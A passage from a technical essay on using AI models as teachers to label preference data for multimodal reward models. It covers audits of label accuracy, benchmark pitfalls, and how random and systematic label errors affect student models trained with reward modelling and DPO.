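The same 344 matches could also come from a teacher that does well on most tasks and fails on one:

| Type of question | Pairs | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| Documents | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| Charts | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| All | 400 | 344 | 86% |

This teacher's labels on charts are no more accurate than chance. A student trained on them would learn almost nothing reliable about charts, even though the teacher's overall accuracy looks good. With only 40 chart pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the developer would want to audit more. Auditing 100 would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

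If the audit includes extra chart pairs, the overall average should weight each group by its share of the full dataset. Here charts make up 10 per cent of the data and have 45 per cent agreement, while the other questions have 90.6 per cent. The overall figure is therefore 0.9 × 90.6 + 0.1 × 45, or about 86 per cent, however many chart pairs the auditors check.

*MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether multimodal models notice flaws in what users give them, reports its judges' accuracy by question group. Three graduate annotators and a panel of three judge models used the same guide to score answers to 180 questions covering every subtype. The panel's accuracy against the human verdicts was 78 per cent overall, but 88 per cent in one of the three main groups and 75 and 73 per cent in the others. Kappa was 0.71, above the 0.61 threshold for "substantial" agreement under a 1977 convention, but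 that threshold does not establish whether labels are good enough to train on.

The differences can be much larger. In the part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) that tests reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 37 to 89 per cent depending on the type of pair, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 67 to 87 per cent. If the developer has the teacher's own answers, it is also worth measuring accuracy separately on questions the teacher could and could not answer itself, as Krumdick and colleagues did for judges.

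### The human checks in Silkie and VLFeedback

Early multimodal datasets came with small audits. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, described the first version of the VLFeedback dataset and a model trained on it. They asked three annotators to compare the answers in 100 random pairs, following the guidelines given to GPT-4V. For the 2024 *VLFeedback* paper, Li and colleagues repeated the check with six volunteers, who worked in two groups on 200 ordinary pairs and 200 pairs from prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers.

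| Audit | Pairs | Agreement between people and GPT-4V | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie | 100 | 83.1% | – |
| VLFeedback, ordinary prompts | 200 | 76% | 76% |
| VLFeedback, unsafe prompts | 200 | 71% | 69% |

The lower figure in the second paper may be due to chance, since the margins of error are about 7 points for the first audit and 6 for each of the others.

GPT-4V agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, and the researchers concluded that it could reliably stand in for human annotators. But matching a single annotator is a low standard. If people's mistakes were independent, their 76 per cent agreement would mean that each was right about 86 per cent of the time. By the formula above, GPT-4V's labels would then also be about 86 per cent accurate, with roughly one in seven wrong. The same calculation gives 84 per cent for the unsafe prompts.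 Some of the published disagreements arose because GPT-4V misjudged the image, and more carefully worded guidelines might not prevent such errors.

GPT-4V scored four answers to each question on three criteria for about $0.004 per question, or roughly $330 for all 82,400 questions. This produced 399,400 preference pairs at less than a tenth of a cent each. According to the paper, this labelling costs about a forty-fifth as much per question as human annotation, but its comparison table lists $0.50 per sample for one human-labelled dataset, which is 125 times the GPT-4V cost per question.

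### The teacher's score on public benchmarks

A developer who hasn't audited the labels can look up how accurately the teacher judges pairs that people have already judged. GPT-4o scored 65.4 per cent on *VL-RewardBench* when the benchmark was introduced, and the best models scored about 72 per cent on *Multimodal RewardBench*, whose pairs experts labelled. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks and on a third from the MM-RLHF project.

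| Benchmark | Pairs | Overall | Weakest category | Strongest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | 70.2% | General requests, 52.5% | Reasoning, 76.7% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | 75.3% | General preference, 57.5% | Safety, 99.8% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 68.2% | Short text, 55.9% | Long text, 91.9% |

GPT-5.2 had no reference answers in these tests, so the scores do not measure its accuracy as a labeller. That accuracy is probably higher, because labelling uses reference answers and the agreement rule, but only an audit could establish by how much.

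The pairs differ too. *VL-RewardBench* is deliberately difficult, so a teacher may do better on ordinary training data. The benchmark's answers come from models other than the six in Zhang and colleagues' pool. The category scores are more useful for deciding what to audit first. GPT-5.2 was little better than chance on general requests and preferences, where references help least because many different answers can be good. Some of its apparent mistakes there may reflect differences in taste.

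Newer models do somewhat better. *MJ1* (2026), which introduced a small multimodal judge, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 76.3 per cent on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70.9 per cent. Human experts score above 90 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro came out in 2025, so current teachers may have narrowed the gap with humans. However, much of this benchmark involves judging generated or edited images, which is a different task from labelling written answers.

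Mistakes in running a benchmark can also make a score meaningless. Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation of R1-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before it chooses, had always put the preferred answer first. A model that always picked the first answer would have scored 100 per cent. When they re-evaluated the released model, it scored 50.8, 53.0 and 47.6 per cent on the three benchmarks, about the same as guessing. These scores may understate its accuracy when it does give a verdict, because it often got stuck repeating itself and left many samples without a readable one.

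Overlap between training and test data is another problem. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in *VL-RewardBench* overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80 per cent on those pairs, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for models not trained on them. On the other 921 pairs, the fine-tuned models had no lead. Zhang and colleagues also used RLAIF-V, but say they removed samples that overlapped with the benchmarks.

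### The student's score and agreement among judges

A student's benchmark score is an even less direct measure of label accuracy, because it also depends on the number and variety of the pairs and on the model the developer started from. Whether added labels appear to help or harm the student can also depend on the choice of benchmark and how the scores are averaged. Zhang and colleagues added about 472,000 uncorrected pairs from five public datasets to 470,000 of their own. The student's accuracy over all 6,128 test comparisons fell from 79.4 to 75.5 per cent, but the average that counts the three benchmarks equally rose from 81.0 to 81.7. Accuracy on one of the three, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, rose from 84.7 to 92.9 per cent. One of the five added datasets, MM-RLHF, comes from the same project as that benchmark.

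Agreement among judges can be measured without human labels. The three judges in *MMPCBench* had a multi-rater kappa of 0.70 among themselves, and the human annotators had 0.76. Such agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the judges make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

Testing whether a judge agrees with itself is a cheaper check. If a judge prefers a different answer when the order of the two answers is swapped, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong, so the test reveals some errors without known labels. In Feng and colleagues' text-only tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2 per cent of easy pairs and 25.0 per cent of hard ones, while GPT-5-chat was inconsistent on 14.3 and 43.6 per cent. Across 13 judges, the ranking by inconsistency closely matched the ranking by errors against known labels, with a correlation of 0.89. The full test costs less than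 $7 with an inexpensive judge.

The test is useful for ruling out a poor teacher, but passing it does not show that a teacher is good, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Adding more judges helped little. A panel of three strong models reduced inconsistency on hard pairs to 24.5 per cent, compared with 25.0 per cent for its best member.

### When a lower score goes with better results

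Developers often use a reward model for best-of-N selection, in which the answering model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *VL-RewardBench* reports a correlation above 0.9 between judges' scores on the benchmark and the accuracy of the answers they pick on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions. This supports using the benchmark to compare judges of very different ability on questions with one right answer. However, some of the benchmark's pairs come from MMMU-Pro, which probably strengthens the correlation.

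Zhang and colleagues found a less consistent link between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness. They compared their own reward model with two older ones, Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward. Theirs had the highest overall benchmark accuracy and also improved answers the most. Skywork was more accurate than IXC on the two larger benchmarks and did better in eight of nine tests where each model picked the best of four answers. But when they used each model to build preference pairs for DPO, the student trained on IXC's choices beat the one trained on Skywork's on all three tests. Selection also sometimes lowered scores. When Skywork chose among Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, the score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, fell from 57.8 to 54.9.

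The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues that found the overlap with RLAIF-V gives a clearer example. Their reward model is a small scoring layer on top of a Qwen3-VL model whose own weights stay fixed. They first trained the layer to prefer real captions to altered copies, for instance with a red fence changed to blue, and it scored 67.9 per cent on *VL-RewardBench*. They then trained it on 3,462 pairs of the answering models' own outputs, in which simple programs had marked one right and the other wrong. Its benchmark score fell to 61.5 per cent, and its accuracy on the hallucination part from 76.9 to 68.8 per cent.

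The retrained version had lower benchmark scores than the earlier versions but was better at avoiding hallucinations in practice. When it chose among 16 captions for each photograph, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 7.1) than for the captions the models produced by default. On captioning prompts kept out of its training, the reduction was 4.1 points. The earlier versions brought no such improvement.

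The benchmark and best-of-N selection require the reward model to make different distinctions. The benchmark's pairs contain answers from other models, whose errors are much like those in the altered captions from the first round of training. In best-of-N selection, the reward model must tell apart 16 captions by one model, which tend to contain that model's usual mistakes. Similarly, a teacher's labels may be accurate on other models' answers but not on the student's.

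One limit of this result is that the program that counted absent objects also supplied the captioning labels. It covers only a fixed list of everyday objects, so the chosen captions may still have other mistakes or leave out useful details. About 70 per cent of the new training pairs were about mathematics and academic questions, and on such questions the retrained version was no better at choosing answers than an earlier one. The benchmark score also does not always fall. When the researchers did something similar with a 4-billion-parameter model and built on the earlier training, its score on *VL-RewardBench* rose from 68.0 to 69.0 per cent.

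Two other versions had similar overall scores but different strengths. The researchers trained them on separate parts of the altered captions, divided by whether CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, could detect the change. Their scores on the main categories of *Multimodal RewardBench* were 59.7 and 60.3 per cent. On *VL-RewardBench*, the first scored 72.0 per cent on hallucination and 63.4 per cent on reasoning, while the second scored 78.4 and 56.8 per cent.

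### How much human checking a second judge can save

Since audits are slow, a developer might use a second model to check the teacher's labels and have people check only a few of them. The second model will be biased, but the developer can correct for this using the pairs that people also check. Suppose the model approves 90 per cent of all the teacher's labels. On the audited pairs, it approves 91 per cent, while people approve only 86 per cent. Its approval rate there is 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the teacher's accuracy on the whole dataset is 85 per cent.

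Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much this kind of correction can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, each recorded as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the human labels become worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model under evaluation, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, and the factor cannot exceed 2. In a labelling project, the model under evaluation is the teacher. If the second judge is no more accurate than the teacher, replacing an audit of 400 pairs would still take at least 200 human-checked pairs.

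The reduction in audit size is usually smaller. Suppose the teacher and the second judge are each right 86 per cent of the time and err independently. Then ρ² is about 0.34, the factor is 1.5, and the audit needs about 263 pairs. If the judge has the same accuracy but detects only half of the teacher's mistakes, perhaps because both misread charts in the same way, the audit needs about 330.

The limit applies even when the judge often agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show that at any level of agreement from 50 per cent up to, but not including, 100 per cent, the judge's verdicts may not reduce the number of human labels needed. If the estimate is not corrected, a judge that agrees with people on 86 per cent of verdicts may also put the teacher's accuracy up to 14 percentage points too high or too low.

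If a developer uses a judge to choose between two teachers that are both more accurate than the judge, it can rank them in the wrong order, because it counts a correct label as a mistake whenever its own answer is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking is completely reversed when there are two possible verdicts and every teacher is right wherever the judge is right.

Their experiments used only text. On multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the possible saving somewhat, but it stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

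A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the teacher could reduce human labelling by a factor of up to 4, rather than 2. This might be possible if checking a label is much easier than producing one, for example if the judge has the table of numbers behind a chart and the teacher saw only the picture. But if the teacher is already the best available model and the judge would see the same image and reference, the developer has no obvious source of a better judge and will still need people for at least half of the audit.

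## What random label errors do to the student

Suppose an audit finds that 85 per cent of a teacher's labels are right. The effect of the other 15 per cent on the student depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Real teachers rarely err purely at random, but random errors are a useful baseline because their effect depends mainly on how common they are. Most of the experiments below used only text.

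### How flips shrink the margin

Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and let e be the probability that an error then flips the label. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and no flip occurs, or if the annotator prefers B and a flip does occur. The probability that the label favours A is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below ½, q stays on the same side of ½ as p, so the labels still favour the better answer on balance. At e = ½ they carry no information, and above that they favour the worse answer.

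Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds of the preference, log(q/(1 − q)). If p is 0.90 and e is 0.15, q is 0.78 and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27. The table shows the effect of 15 per cent flips on a close preference, a fairly clear one and a very clear one.

| True preference p | Observed preference q | Reward gap from clean labels | Reward gap from flipped labels |
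|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Random label errors shrink clear preferences the most. Even if every careful annotator would choose "March, 50" over the fuller answer with the wrong number, the gap could not exceed log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. At that gap, the small updates from the many correct labels cancel the large opposing updates from the few wrong ones.

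The same happens in DPO, where the gap is β times the change in the answers' relative log-probability. With β at 0.1 and p at 0.90, randomly flipping 15 per cent of the labels reduces that change from 22.0 to 12.7, so the student stays closer to its starting point. When preferences are close, the flips have about the same effect as training on clean labels with β raised to 0.1/0.7, or 0.14.

### How many more pairs noisy labels require

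Flips also make a limited dataset less precise. If a student averages n labels on similar pairs, the random error in that average is at most about 1/(2√n). Flipping a fraction e of the labels leaves this error roughly the same size but multiplies the average preference in the labels by 1 − 2e. The student therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to measure the preference with the same relative precision.

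Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor. The error in the student's learned parameters is at most proportional to

(1/(1 − 2e)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Setting the bound for m noisy pairs equal to the bound for n clean ones gives m = n/(1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Noisy pairs needed to match 100,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 123,000 |
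| 10% | 156,000 |
| 15% | 204,000 |
| 20% | 278,000 |
| 30% | 625,000 |
| 40% | 2,500,000 |

At a flip rate of 15 per cent, a dataset the size of Zhang and colleagues' (337,000 pairs) would be worth about 165,000 clean pairs.

The bound describes a worst case, and results on an easy task can be much better. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, keeping only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive. According to the table, 10,000 pairs with 40 per cent of the labels flipped are equivalent to only 400 clean pairs. After 1,000 steps of ordinary DPO with that share flipped, the model's average score for positive sentiment was 0.88, compared with 0.99 after training on clean labels.

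The bound also assumes a loss function that corrects for a known flip rate. With the ordinary loss, extra pairs make the student's estimate more precise, but it settles on the shrunken gap of 1.27 instead of the true 2.20. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) separately measured the error in the direction of the learned preferences, which determines how the student ranks answers, and the overall error, which also includes the size of the gaps. With 10 to 40 per cent random flips, ordinary DPO and a corrected version had the same average error in direction, 0.383, compared with 0.150 for training on the true labels. But the overall error was 0.632 for ordinary DPO and 0.406 for the corrected version.

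Shrunken gaps between reward scores matter little when the reward model only has to pick the best of several answers, because that depends only on the ranking. They matter more in reinforcement learning, which balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Swapping labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how reward models respond to randomly flipped preference labels. The training data were 160,800 text-only pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the pairs, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The test used another 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

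The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10 per cent of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent, when it was still above 61 per cent. It dropped to chance only when half of the labels were swapped. The reward margin, the average gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers, shrank at much lower swap rates. Wu estimated from a curve fitted to the results that the margin halves at a swap rate of 16.3 per cent for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma.

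DeBERTa's figure fits the formula above. With a true preference of 0.90, the gap halves at a flip rate of about 19 per cent, and with 0.99 at about 8 per cent. For very close preferences it halves at 25 per cent, the highest rate the formula gives. Gemma's margin therefore shrank less than the formula predicts. The formula describes a student that fits the label frequencies exactly, and a model trained on each pair once may not do so. Gemma's estimate is also less certain, because Wu tested no swap rate between 30 and 50 per cent.

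Wu estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the original labels were already wrong, based on a 63 per cent agreement between annotators and Anthropic's researchers. That estimate may be too low. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 63 per cent agreement would mean each was wrong about a quarter of the time, although some disagreements are surely matters of taste. Even if only 12.5 per cent of the original labels were wrong, swapping 16.3 per cent of the labels would bring the total error rate to about 25 per cent. The total is slightly less than the sum of the two rates because some swaps correct a wrong label.

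Wu then had each DeBERTa or Gemma reward model choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored its choices with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels. The gain over a random choice was 0.335 points for the uncorrupted model and practically zero for the one trained with half of the labels swapped. Yet every reward model's own score for its chosen answer rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of four even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who watched only those scores would therefore have seen steady improvement even from the model whose choices were barely better than random.

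### Why accuracy can look healthy

Accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher reward, so a reward gap that shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27 still counts as correct. The student makes mistakes only when the random error in its rewards is large enough to reverse a gap.

Suppose the student's estimate of each gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With clean labels, it would correctly rank nearly all pairs with a true preference of 0.90 and about 79 per cent of those with a preference of 0.60. With 15 per cent of labels flipped, it would correctly rank 99 and 71 per cent. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy would fall by only about 4 points, to 85 per cent, even though the estimated gaps for the 0.90 pairs would shrink by 42 per cent. On a test of only the 0.90 pairs, accuracy would barely change. In practice, flips would also increase the random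 error, so accuracy would fall somewhat further.

Wrong labels in the test set also make the damage look smaller than it is. If 12.5 per cent of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured drop in accuracy is only three quarters of the real one. DeBERTa's measured loss of 4.5 points with 30 per cent of its training labels swapped would then be a real loss of 6 points.

Accuracy can also stay almost the same while many individual rankings change, because the changes partly cancel out. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3 per cent of the test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. Judged by the test labels, about 6 per cent of the pairs must have changed from right to wrong and about 5 per cent from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen between any two training runs, even with the same labels.

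DeBERTa also relied more on length as the signal weakened. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped. The swaps were unrelated to length, so a student can develop a bias even from random errors.

A larger reward model showed a bigger drop in accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained one with 8 billion parameters on text-only data and replaced some of the labels with random ones. A random label still favours the right answer about half the time, so replacing 25 per cent of the labels resembles flipping about 12.5 per cent. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3 to 80.4 per cent when 25 per cent of the labels were random, and to 75.7 per cent when half were. The losses may look larger than Wu's partly because the two studies used different tests, and a test with fewer wrong labels shows more of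 the damage.

### Random flips in DPO

Luo and colleagues also tested flips on a real language model. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 text-only comparisons, with up to 30 per cent of the labels flipped at random. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of the same model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50 per cent means the two are equally good.

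| Labels flipped | Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

Performance declined steadily as more labels were flipped, and no error rate was harmless. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the model lost almost twice as often as it won.

Training on flipped labels can be better than no preference training. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compared DPO-trained models with the models they started from. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the DPO-trained models still won 54.5 to 69.8 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and the text-only task. Without flips, they won 72.2 to 85.4 per cent. This fits the formula, since labels with 40 per cent flipped still favour the better answer, but only by a fifth of the original margin.

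Here too, the choice of measure can hide the harm from label errors. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on text-only safety preferences. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 30 per cent, the model's win rate fell only from 44.2 to 41.8 per cent, but the share of its responses that one safety classifier marked as unsafe rose from 57 to 69 per cent. A second classifier marked fewer responses as unsafe, but their share also rose, from 19 to 25 per cent.

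### Noisy labels on reasoning steps

The closest multimodal evidence comes from *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The paper studies a dataset of about 565,000 solutions to visual problems, with 3.17 million labelled steps.

To label each step, a model continued the solution from that point 16 times. The step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right final answer, so no teacher judged the step itself. A faulty step can easily pass this test. If each continuation has a 5 per cent chance of recovering from the fault, the step has a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of being labelled correct.

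Li and colleagues model the errors with the same flip formula and calculate how they affect training. For a step that is correct with probability q, the average squared size of an update is proportional to q(1 − q) once the student has learned the right probabilities. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped, it becomes

(1 − 4e) × q(1 − q) + e

The value is 0.25 for an uncertain step with q at 0.5, with or without flips. Flipping 15 per cent of labels raises it from 0.010 to 0.154 for a nearly certain step with q at 0.99, a more than 15-fold increase. Random errors therefore disturb the student most on the clearest examples, where it should have almost nothing left to learn if it is well trained.

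Li and colleagues conclude that noisy updates limit these models more than a shortage of data. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a random quarter of the solutions, its F1 score against human step labels was 63.4, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset. They then ranked the solutions, favouring those that mixed right and wrong steps and in which a high share of the continuations from steps marked correct succeeded. Training on the top 10 per cent gave an F1 score of 65.5, against 62.9 for a random 10 per cent. With a second model, the selected 10 per cent fell slightly short of the full dataset.

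Reliable labels alone were not enough. Training on the quarter of the solutions with the most reliable positive labels gave a score of 62.8, worse than training on a random quarter. The quarter with the lowest average success rates gave 64.2, even though its positive labels were the least reliable, probably because it contained more than three times as many faulty steps as the random quarter. Only 3.6 per cent of steps in the full dataset carry an error label, so a student gains a lot from seeing more of these steps.

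The formula assumes that a flip is equally likely in either direction. These labels probably pass faulty steps more often than they fail correct ones, and more data would not remove that bias. The bias could also explain why using more of the dataset helped so little. Preference pairs have another source of noise, the teacher's own judgment, so the figures do not carry over directly to a set like Zhang and colleagues'.

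### How a student can judge better than its teacher

Zhang and colleagues' student, trained only on GPT-5.2's labels, scored 78.7 per cent overall, against 74.1 per cent for GPT-5.2 judging without references. The student led on all three benchmarks, by 7.5 points on VL-RewardBench, 3.5 on Multimodal RewardBench and 13.0 on the small MM-RLHF-RewardBench. With 6,128 comparisons in total, the overall lead of 4.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The study does not isolate the cause, but at least three explanations are plausible.

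GPT-5.2 had references when it labelled the pairs but not when it was tested on the benchmarks, so its labels may well be more accurate than the student's verdicts. If so, the student has outperformed only GPT-5.2 without references, not the teacher that labelled its training data. Testing GPT-5.2 on the benchmarks with references would help to settle this.

A teacher has to judge every test pair, but a labelling pipeline can filter out doubtful ones. The agreement rule accounts for 1.8 points of the lead and the repaired answer sets for 0.8, though the rule was added last and its gain might have been different without the repairs. References, averaging or the student's own abilities could account for the other 2.0 points.

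**Averaging of errors.** Suppose five similar pairs all test whether an answer gives the right height for a bar, and each label has an independent 85 per cent chance of being right. The majority of the five will be right 97 per cent of the time, so a student that learns one rule from all five, instead of reproducing each label, can be more accurate than the labels. Wu's results show this kind of averaging. Swapping 30 per cent of the training labels lowered DeBERTa's measured accuracy by only 4.5 points.

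Averaging works only if the student does not memorise the wrong labels and the errors don't repeat across similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues went through their data just once, which gave the student less opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for simple linear students that a teacher's value depends on how much of its error remains after the student has learned from it. The student picks up errors that resemble a rule it can learn, but not errors it cannot fit. A teacher that makes more mistakes can therefore train a better student than one that makes fewer. They also prove that a developer cannot tell from unlabelled data alone which teacher is more useful, so at least some trusted labels are needed.

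The student itself may also have contributed. It started as Qwen3-VL-8B, which could already interpret images and text. It also scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect the scores.

Averaging can remove some of a teacher's mistakes, but it cannot supply knowledge that the labels never conveyed. Zhang and colleagues' results by category suggest where a student can improve on its teacher, although their final student also learned from other datasets, including human labels. On Multimodal RewardBench, it beat GPT-5.2 by 79.5 to 60.7 per cent on general correctness and by 87.0 to 78.2 per cent on mathematics. It trailed by 75.7 to 77.5 per cent on knowledge and by 52.6 to 62.5 per cent on coding. Zhang and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to training data that covered too little world knowledge and included no pairs about code.

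## What systematic teacher errors do to the student

Two teachers can make the same number of mistakes and still train very different students. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the longer answer is right in 800 of them and the shorter answer in 200. One teacher favours longer answers, so it mislabels only 40 of the 800 (5 per cent) but 120 of the 200 (60 per cent), or 160 pairs in total. Another teacher mislabels 16 per cent of all pairs at random, which is also 160.

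| | Teacher that favours length | Teacher with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels where the longer answer is right | 40 of 800 | 128 of 800 |
| Wrong labels where the shorter answer is right | 120 of 200 | 32 of 200 |
| Label accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 880 | 704 |

The two teachers have the same overall label accuracy, but where the shorter answer is right, 120 of the length-favouring teacher's 200 labels are wrong. An audit that reports only accuracy would not show this difference. A student that fits those 200 labels exactly will give the longer, wrong answer a reward lead of log(120/80), or 0.41. With the randomly erring teacher, the shorter, right answer leads by log(168/32), or 1.66.

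A student that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart may learn from length alone. If every label were correct, the log-odds in favour of the longer answer would be log(800/200), or 1.39. Random errors reduce this to 0.87, while the length-favouring teacher raises it to 1.99. Length is a useful clue in this dataset, but the biased labels make it look more useful than it is.

### Why more data does not remove the error

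Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but systematic errors add up. The table shows how often the student would be wrong if it followed the majority label on similar pairs in which the shorter answer is right.

| Number of labels | Teacher with random errors | Teacher that favours length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 68% |
| 101 | almost never | 98% |

More labels from the length-favouring teacher only make the student more certain of the wrong answer. When errors are random flips, the labels favour the worse answer once the error rate passes one half. The same rule applies here within a group of pairs, even though the error rate for the whole dataset is only 16 per cent.

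Extra data helps if its errors differ from the teacher's. In the example, pairs of the neglected kind have 80 right labels and 120 wrong ones. Adding 41 correctly labelled pairs of that kind would give the right labels a bare majority, 121 to 120. Adding another million pairs labelled by the same teacher would leave the proportions unchanged.

### Better teachers and better students in image generation

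Researchers can look for transfer by having several teachers label similar data and checking whether the students rank in the same order as their teachers. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* describes such a test. Its dataset, VisionPrefer, contains labels for generated images, so the student judges images instead of written answers.

The researchers compared the choices of GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA 1.6 34B with human choices in two existing datasets. GPT-4V was the most accurate, at close to 70 per cent or above, and LLaVA was clearly the least accurate. Qualified human annotators agree on 65 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 78 per cent in the other. Each model then labelled about 1.2 million choices by the same procedure. The reward models trained on these labels ranked in the same order as their teachers.

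Three teachers can be ranked in only six ways, so a match would happen by chance one time in six. The result also concerns overall accuracy and does not show whether any particular error passes from teacher to student.

Another experiment with VisionPrefer comes closer to that. GPT-4V had scored each picture on four qualities: how well it followed the prompt, how attractive it was, how free of distortion, and how harmless. The picture with the higher average score counted as the better one. The researchers left out the harmlessness scores, trained a new reward model and used it to tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that invite unsafe content. A detector flagged 20.2 per cent of them, compared with 4.4 per cent when the labels had included harmlessness.

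A teacher that never considered safety would produce much the same labels, so this is good evidence that a consistent blind spot can pass through a reward model to the generator. Leaving out any of the other three scores had a much weaker effect. When people compared outputs on the quality that the missing score measured, the generator's win rate fell by about 1 to 2 points, which could be chance.

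### Flipping labels by length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic errors directly, using only text. They trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public preference data. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped labels according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand label errors.

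| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy by 1.0 point when the flips were random and by 11.6 points when they depended on length. Length-dependent flips lowered accuracy more than random ones at every rate, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain because accuracy with length-dependent flips was lower at 10 per cent than at 20 or 30.

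So few flips may have been enough because the data favoured longer answers only slightly. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one in 59 per cent of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 43 per cent of its harmlessness pairs. Weighted by the size of the two sets, that is about 55 per cent. If Cho and colleagues used both sets, and every flip moved the label from the longer answer to the shorter one, flipping 10 per cent of the labels would reduce the figure to 45 per cent, so the shorter answer would be preferred more often. Random flips at the same rate would reduce it only to 54 per cent.

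Dr. DPO performed well when labels were flipped at random, but it did worse than chance when 20 per cent or more were flipped by length. It discounts labels that don't fit the general pattern, which helps when those labels are mistakes. Here the general pattern had probably become a bias towards short answers, so many of the labels it discounted were correct. Cho and colleagues' own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily reversed by a small change to the model, did better. Its accuracy was 58.3 per cent with 20 per cent of labels flipped by length, but with 40 per cent flipped it fell to 52.0 per cent, the same as ordinary DPO.

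### When systematic errors do less harm

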